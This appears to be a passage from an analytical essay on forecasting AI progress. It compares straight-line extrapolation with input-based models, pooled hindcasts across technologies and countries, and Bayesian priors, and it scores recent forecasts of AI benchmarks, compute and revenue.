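The delay differs so much because the slowdown reduces only the growth that comes after it. If growth falls to a fraction f of its old rate, a threshold that the old trend would have reached D years after the slowdown comes D(1/f − 1) years late. With f at one third, a threshold due one year after the slowdown is two years late, and one due three and a half years after it is seven years late. Allowing for the flattening at the top lengthens the delay for a one-week time horizon at 50% from two years to seven.

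These dates start from the old seven-month doubling time, and recent AI systems have improved faster than that. The model doesn't fully explain the faster growth. In the original data, compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, about 3.3x a year. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025. In the model, that would shorten the doubling time only to about six months, but METR now measures 3.6 months. New tasks account for part of the gap, but better algorithms or AI assistance with research probably account for some of it too. The model assumes there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems doing research keep accelerating progress without more compute.

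### Straight lines against models of inputs

Some forecasters would ignore the inputs and extrapolate the trend in a straight line, at least until investment collapses or AI transforms research. They cite semiconductors, where a model of inputs built in 1990 would probably have forecast badly because few people could have foreseen how engineers would solve each successive problem. In one informal comparison of data up to about 2010, Moore's law tracked calendar time slightly better than it tracked cumulative investment, and much better than it tracked yearly revenue and investment. As chips improved, some things became harder and others easier, and these effects may have roughly cancelled out.

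The chip record is a reason for caution about predicting small bends in a trend, but a weak reason to expect the trend to stay straight when inputs change a lot. Investment in chips grew steadily for most of the period, so the fit could hardly separate the effect of investment from the passage of time. After 2010 investment departed from its steady trend and would probably have predicted progress better than time did, though investment may have slowed because progress had. Chip progress also depends on learning through production, whereas an AI model's time horizon depends on the scale of each training run.

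Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some basic level, and that reasoning from resources is better for tasks it cannot yet do. But arguments from resources vary greatly in strength. Erdil's estimate of a 20% chance of finding human-level algorithms by 2030 assumes that the necessary search is equally likely to take any amount of compute, on a logarithmic scale, up to 10^45 operations. The argument for a limit on spending relies only on the size of the world economy.

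To choose between extrapolating a straight line and modeling inputs, forecasters need a period in which compute growth clearly departs from its trend. Differences between developers are too small to settle the question. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's compute spending grows 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, but after allowing for better chips, the input model implies that Anthropic's time horizons should grow only about a fifth faster. It would be far more informative if compute growth halved across the industry. If time horizons were growing tenfold a year and yearly shocks were 0.3 orders of magnitude, about three years of data on each side of the slowdown would show whether their growth had halved too. With the old seven-month doubling time, it would take more than ten years on each side.

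## What other technologies, expert judgement and past forecasts add

A forecaster with only a few years of AI data can look for similar series with longer records. If many technologies share some parameter, such as the tendency of one fast year to follow another, a few years of data on each may be enough to estimate it, even though no single record is long enough. Statisticians call this pooling. It can only be used to estimate what the series have in common, and it works best if the same shocks don't affect them all.

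### Hindcasts for 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, many of them only 15 or 20 years long, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Of these, 39 are chemicals or metals. For 48 of the 53, unit costs fell by 1% to 11% a year. The other five are transistors, memory chips, hard drives, laser diodes and DNA sequencing, whose costs fell by 30% to 57% a year.

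The test was a series of hindcasts, which are forecasts made as if from a date in the past.

1. Take six consecutive years of a technology's costs, which give five yearly changes. The average change is the estimated drift, and the standard deviation of the changes is the estimated size of a shock.
2. Extend the drift by one to 20 years and compare each forecast with the actual cost.
3. Divide each error by the size of a shock, so that errors for beer and for memory chips are in the same units.
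4. Divide again by the square root of the variance factor for that forecast horizon, which is h + h²/T if shocks are independent.

If every technology follows a random walk with its own drift and its own size of shock, all the rescaled errors should come from one distribution, Student's t with four degrees of freedom. The 6,391 hindcasts fitted this distribution well, but only after Farmer and Lafond allowed for correlated shocks. With independent shocks, the predicted squared errors were about half the actual ones. Their revised model lets a share θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change:

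y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θv(t−1)

A θ of 0.63 matched the errors best, which implies a correlation of 0.45 between one year's change and the next. Estimates of θ from the individual technologies averaged about 0.25, a value the tests rejected. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to fit the same errors they used to test the model, so part of the good fit is circular. Their model has no structural breaks, and a high θ may partly compensate for this by widening the long-range forecast intervals.

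Most of the 6,391 hindcasts overlap, so they contain far less evidence than the same number of independent hindcasts would. To account for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated thousands of artificial datasets with the same lengths and overlaps, then checked whether the real errors looked unusual compared with the simulated ones.

The fit is weaker at forecast horizons beyond 11 years, where costs tended to fall more slowly than forecast, although few records are long enough to test this. Farmer and Lafond also used hindsight to select technologies. They dropped 13 whose full records showed no clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster with only the first six years of one of those records could not have known this, so the results probably make trend extrapolation look better than it was.

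Even so, this is the best available evidence on long forecasts from short records. The hindcasts reach a horizon ratio of 4, higher than a ten-year forecast from any of the AI series would have. They show that such intervals can have roughly the right coverage, but that they have to be wide. With five yearly changes and shocks of 0.3 orders of magnitude, the approximate formula gives a 90% interval that extends 4.6 orders of magnitude on either side of a ten-year forecast.

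Forecast errors shrank as the window grew from four yearly changes to 16, by about as much as one would expect if drift and volatility had stayed constant. There was therefore little reason to discard old data for these technologies.

### Whether AI belongs with these technologies

Training compute grows nearly twice as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing fell, so it lies well outside the range of the 53 technologies. Its shocks also seem to behave differently. Successive changes in the record for the largest training run have a correlation of −0.52, whereas the pooled estimate implies 0.45. The difference is more than three standard errors, although chance variation in release timing explains part of it.

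The choice between these correlations greatly affects the width of the forecast interval. Using the pooled θ would widen the random walk's ten-year interval for compute by a third, from 2.2–11.1 orders of magnitude to 0.7–12.6. Using the slow averages of the compute record would instead narrow the interval to 4.3–9.0. The slow averages are probably the better choice for compute, because the compute record is fairly strong evidence against the correlation found in the other technologies.

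Pooling is more useful for one component of compute, the performance of AI chips per dollar. This has improved 1.49x a year, within the range of 1.4x to 1.8x for the four types of computer and laser hardware in the dataset. It is also a measure of cost per unit, which is what Farmer and Lafond studied.

Spending on AI is more like a volume of production than a cost, and their early work suggested that production departs from exponential growth more systematically than cost does. They roughly extrapolated that solar energy would reach 20% of energy consumption by 2027, but warned that they had no good error estimates. Solar energy is still far short of that share.

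The price of a fixed level of AI performance is also a unit cost, but it falls 13-fold a year, three times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing when measured in orders of magnitude. Capability is even harder to compare with these technologies, because pooling requires a unit that keeps the same meaning over time. A kilowatt-hour meets that requirement fairly well. Farmer and Lafond were less satisfied with television sets, which improved greatly in quality while their prices fell. Neither a METR time horizon nor a point on the ECI is as stable as a kilowatt-hour.

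Adding data on production may not improve the forecasts much either. Farmer and Lafond cite a 2013 study of nearly the same technologies by Nagy and colleagues, in which forecasts based on cumulative production were about as accurate as those based on elapsed time.

### Pooling across countries

Farmer and Lafond pooled data across technologies to set the width of their intervals, but based each technology's central forecast only on its own record. *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) also uses data from other countries in each country's central forecast. It models output per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017 as a shared global growth path plus a slowly changing gap for each country. Countries with similar histories can share part of their gap.

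They then ran the same model on data from one country at a time. The intervals were usually much wider, and some of the central forecasts were absurd. South Korea's output per person, for example, was forecast to reach more than six times that of the United States after 100 years, because the model extended Korea's rapid growth without data from other countries. With all the countries included, Korea's forecast converges gradually towards the global path.

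Pooling did much less to reduce uncertainty about the global path. The 67% interval for average US growth over the next 50 years is still 0.6% to 2.7% a year. Much of that width depends on how far global growth wanders, and 118 years of data hardly changed Müller and colleagues' prior assumptions about this. The data also did not change their assumption that an unusual period of global growth has a half-life of 50 to 150 years. When they allowed global growth to wander more, the intervals widened and the median forecast fell, because the model gave more weight to the slow growth of recent decades.

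This limits how much pooling can help with AI. The records of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are not independent, because the companies buy similar chips, read the same research and depend on many of the same investors. Comparing them helps to estimate how one company's progress differs from the frontier's, but the frontier's own drift must still be estimated from a single short series.

Shared errors also appeared when Müller and colleagues tested their model on the past. Its forecasts from data up to 1977 were too optimistic about how countries would do relative to the global path, and about half the outcomes fell in the lowest quarter of the forecast distribution. Its forecasts from 1987 and 1997 were reasonably well calibrated. The test produced only six forecasts of the global path, and these overlapped.

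### Expert and statistical ranges

Experts can use information that a data series does not contain, such as factory plans or physical limits. For world economic growth, their ranges are about as wide as the statistical ones. *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) compared an expert survey with a statistical method. In its main estimate for 2010 to 2100, output per person grows at a median of 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. One standard deviation either side gives 1.0% to 3.2%, close to the 67% interval of 1.1% to 3.0% that Müller and colleagues obtained for the next 100 years.

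Over 90 years, growth of 1.0% a year multiplies output per person by 2.4, and growth of 3.2% a year multiplies it by 17. Christensen and colleagues concluded that existing forecasts had substantially understated the uncertainty about growth.

The agreement between experts and statistical models is only mildly reassuring, because the experts know the same economic history that the models use. Experts can also share an error for a long time. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

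Expert opinion is still useful for checking specific assumptions about AI. Most of the previous section's interval for training compute required spending to grow beyond what the world economy could support, unless AI transformed the economy. Economists and other experts surveyed in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* mostly don't expect this. Their median forecast for US growth is 2.5% a year, rising to about 4% if AI progress is rapid. Ten years at 4% instead of 2.5% would make the economy 16% larger, which adds less than 0.1 orders of magnitude to the compute it could pay for.

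### Combining a prior with a short record

A prior lets a forecaster add a known amount of outside knowledge to a forecast. Suppose the prior for the drift of training compute is normal and centred on 0.40 orders of magnitude (2.5x) a year, the recent growth rate of the computing capacity of AI chips sold. The prior's standard deviation, σ, expresses how far growth in the compute of the largest training runs might depart from this rate.

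If yearly shocks have standard deviation s, the prior counts for as much as n years of data, where n = s²/σ². The combined estimate is a weighted average:

drift = (T × average growth in the record + n × prior mean)/(T + n)

The variance of the forecast error has the same form as before, with T + n in place of T:

s²[h + h²/(T + n)]

When s is 0.3, a prior with σ = 0.15 carries as much weight as four years of data, and a prior with σ = 0.05 carries as much as 36 years. The table combines each prior with two records, both showing average growth of 0.65.

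| Span in years (T) | Standard deviation of the prior (σ) | Weight on the record | Central ten-year forecast, orders of magnitude | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | no prior | 100% | 6.5 | 4.1–8.9 |
| 7 | 0.15 | 64% | 5.6 | 3.4–7.7 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 16% | 4.4 | 2.7–6.1 |
| 16 | no prior | 100% | 6.5 | 4.5–8.5 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 80% | 6.0 | 4.1–7.9 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 31% | 4.8 | 3.1–6.5 |

The looser prior mostly shifts the interval down and narrows it only slightly. With seven years of data, it lowers the central forecast by 0.9 orders of magnitude and makes the interval 11% narrower. With 16 years, it lowers the forecast by 0.5 orders of magnitude and makes the interval 4% narrower. Most of the remaining width comes from future shocks, which no prior on the drift can reduce.

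The tighter prior narrows the seven-year interval by 29%, but most of that precision comes from the forecaster's confidence. With this prior, seven years of growth at 0.65 a year get less than a fifth of the weight in the estimate.

These calculations assume constant drift. If the growth rate itself wanders, the forecaster also needs a prior for the size of its yearly shocks, which a 16-year record can do little to correct. With the looser prior on drift, shocks to growth of 0.05 a year account for 42% of the ten-year error variance. Shocks of 0.10 account for 74% and widen the 90% interval from 1.9 orders of magnitude on either side under constant drift to about 3.7. These figures are still too low because they ignore the extra uncertainty about today's growth rate.

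### Priors in the choice of curve

A forecaster who fits a curve also has a prior, but doesn't state it. By fitting a straight line to log compute, they assume that the growth rate is constant. If they fit a quadratic instead, they treat every yearly change in the growth rate, however extreme, as equally likely before seeing the data.

Suppose seven yearly growth rates average 0.65 but rise by 0.05 a year, slightly less than one standard error. The table shows how much of that rise a forecaster should extend, given different priors for the yearly change in the growth rate.

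| Prior for the yearly change in growth | Share of the measured rise kept | Ten-year forecast, orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly zero (straight line) | 0% | 6.5 |
| Centred on zero, standard deviation 0.02 | 11% | 7.0 |
| Centred on zero, standard deviation 0.05 | 44% | 8.4 |
| Every value equally likely (quadratic) | 100% | 10.8 |

The two curves differ by more than four orders of magnitude, although the data barely favour one over the other. Few forecasters would defend the prior behind either curve if it were written down. If the prior is explicit, a critic can dispute the 0.02 and calculate how a different value would change the forecast. The forecast interval can also include uncertainty about curvature, which an interval around a straight line leaves out.

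Müller and colleagues acknowledge that other people might choose a different prior for how far global growth wanders, a parameter that is weakly identified, and they report how the forecasts change under alternative priors. People who disagree about 100 years of growth in 113 countries are then disagreeing largely about this one parameter.

### How recent AI forecasts have scored

A record of past forecasts could show whose priors to trust. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. He also scored his own, including those he made after joining the forecasting panel LEAP in August 2025.

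| Quantity | Forecast | Who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 | Todd | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | most forecasters | reached in April 2026 |
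| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance | 4% by the end of 2025 | most forecasters | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 | median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | hundreds of important open problems solved by October 2026 |

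According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months typically took 6 to 18 months. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

Todd explains his errors by saying that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to the earlier rate, so he often forecast something halfway between. That was reasonable given a year of data, but his forecasts were too low because the faster rate lasted. He also misjudged benchmark scores, where a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

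The claim that almost everyone predicted too slow a pace fits less well with a survey in which 421 people forecast, a year ahead, where AI would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath and for a benchmark of machine learning research. It was too low for computer use (60% forecast, 73% actual) and cybersecurity (62%, 82%), and too high for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified (88%, 81%). The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion, nearly double the forecast of $16 billion.

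These forecasters were unusually bullish, since half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their results show that some people anticipated the pace of progress in 2025, but a typical expert may not have. Scoring well one year also doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts the next. Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey but still had to revise her forecasts in early 2026, in an essay titled *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

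The *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the pace of AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the quantities it forecast had advanced at about 65% of the predicted rate, and in July they revised this to about 75%. The score depends on how one combines the predictions, and in the original grading, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%, while taking the median would have given 84%.

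The score for METR's time horizon at 80% success depends on which version of the forecast is used. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model behind the scenario, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the forecasters published, which contained an error.

Results from an older tournament agree with Todd's review. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts that 169 superforecasters and subject experts made in mid-2022 on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. In a summary of the results, the institute reports that participants underestimated AI progress on several benchmarks, superforecasters most of all. Across all subjects, though, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate. Underestimates over two periods are more persuasive than underestimates over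 one, but two periods are still few, and these overlap slightly.

### Why these scores say little about ten-year forecasts

Misses on many benchmarks in the same period are not separate pieces of evidence. Epoch AI notes that scores on its five benchmarks are quite correlated, perhaps because they all reflect the same underlying capability. If the forecast errors for n benchmarks have equal variances and every pair has correlation r, they are worth

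n/[1 + (n − 1)r]

independent errors. With a correlation of 0.8, five benchmarks are worth 1.2 independent ones and a hundred are worth 1.25. One surprise, such as the success of reasoning models, can make nearly every forecast too low at once.

The scored forecasts also mostly cover only one or two years, and the assumptions that matter over a decade have little effect over so short a period. In the earlier example, with level shocks of 0.3 a year and shocks to growth of 0.05, leaving out the shocks to growth changes the width of a one-year interval by only 1.4%. By a rough calculation, it would take about 10,000 independent one-year forecasts, or seven independent ten-year forecasts, to tell from the size of the errors alone whether those shocks exist.

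No AI series is long enough to contain seven separate ten-year periods. METR's time horizons, the ECI and the record of frontier language models each cover less than ten years so far. The compute record since 2010 has room for one ten-year test, plus five earlier years to estimate the drift. Five separate ten-year tests, after the same five years for estimating the drift, would require data up to 2065.

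That single test can be run on Epoch AI's current figures, in which the record for the largest training run grew by 0.77 orders of magnitude a year from the end of 2010 to the end of 2015. Extending that trend for ten years overestimates the record at the end of 2025 by a factor of 38, whereas most of the recent misses were underestimates. OpenAI's 2018 compute trend, extended to 2025, was also far too high. The 90% interval from the basic random-walk formula contained the outcome, but it extended almost ten orders of magnitude on either side of the forecast, so it would have contained almost any plausible outcome.
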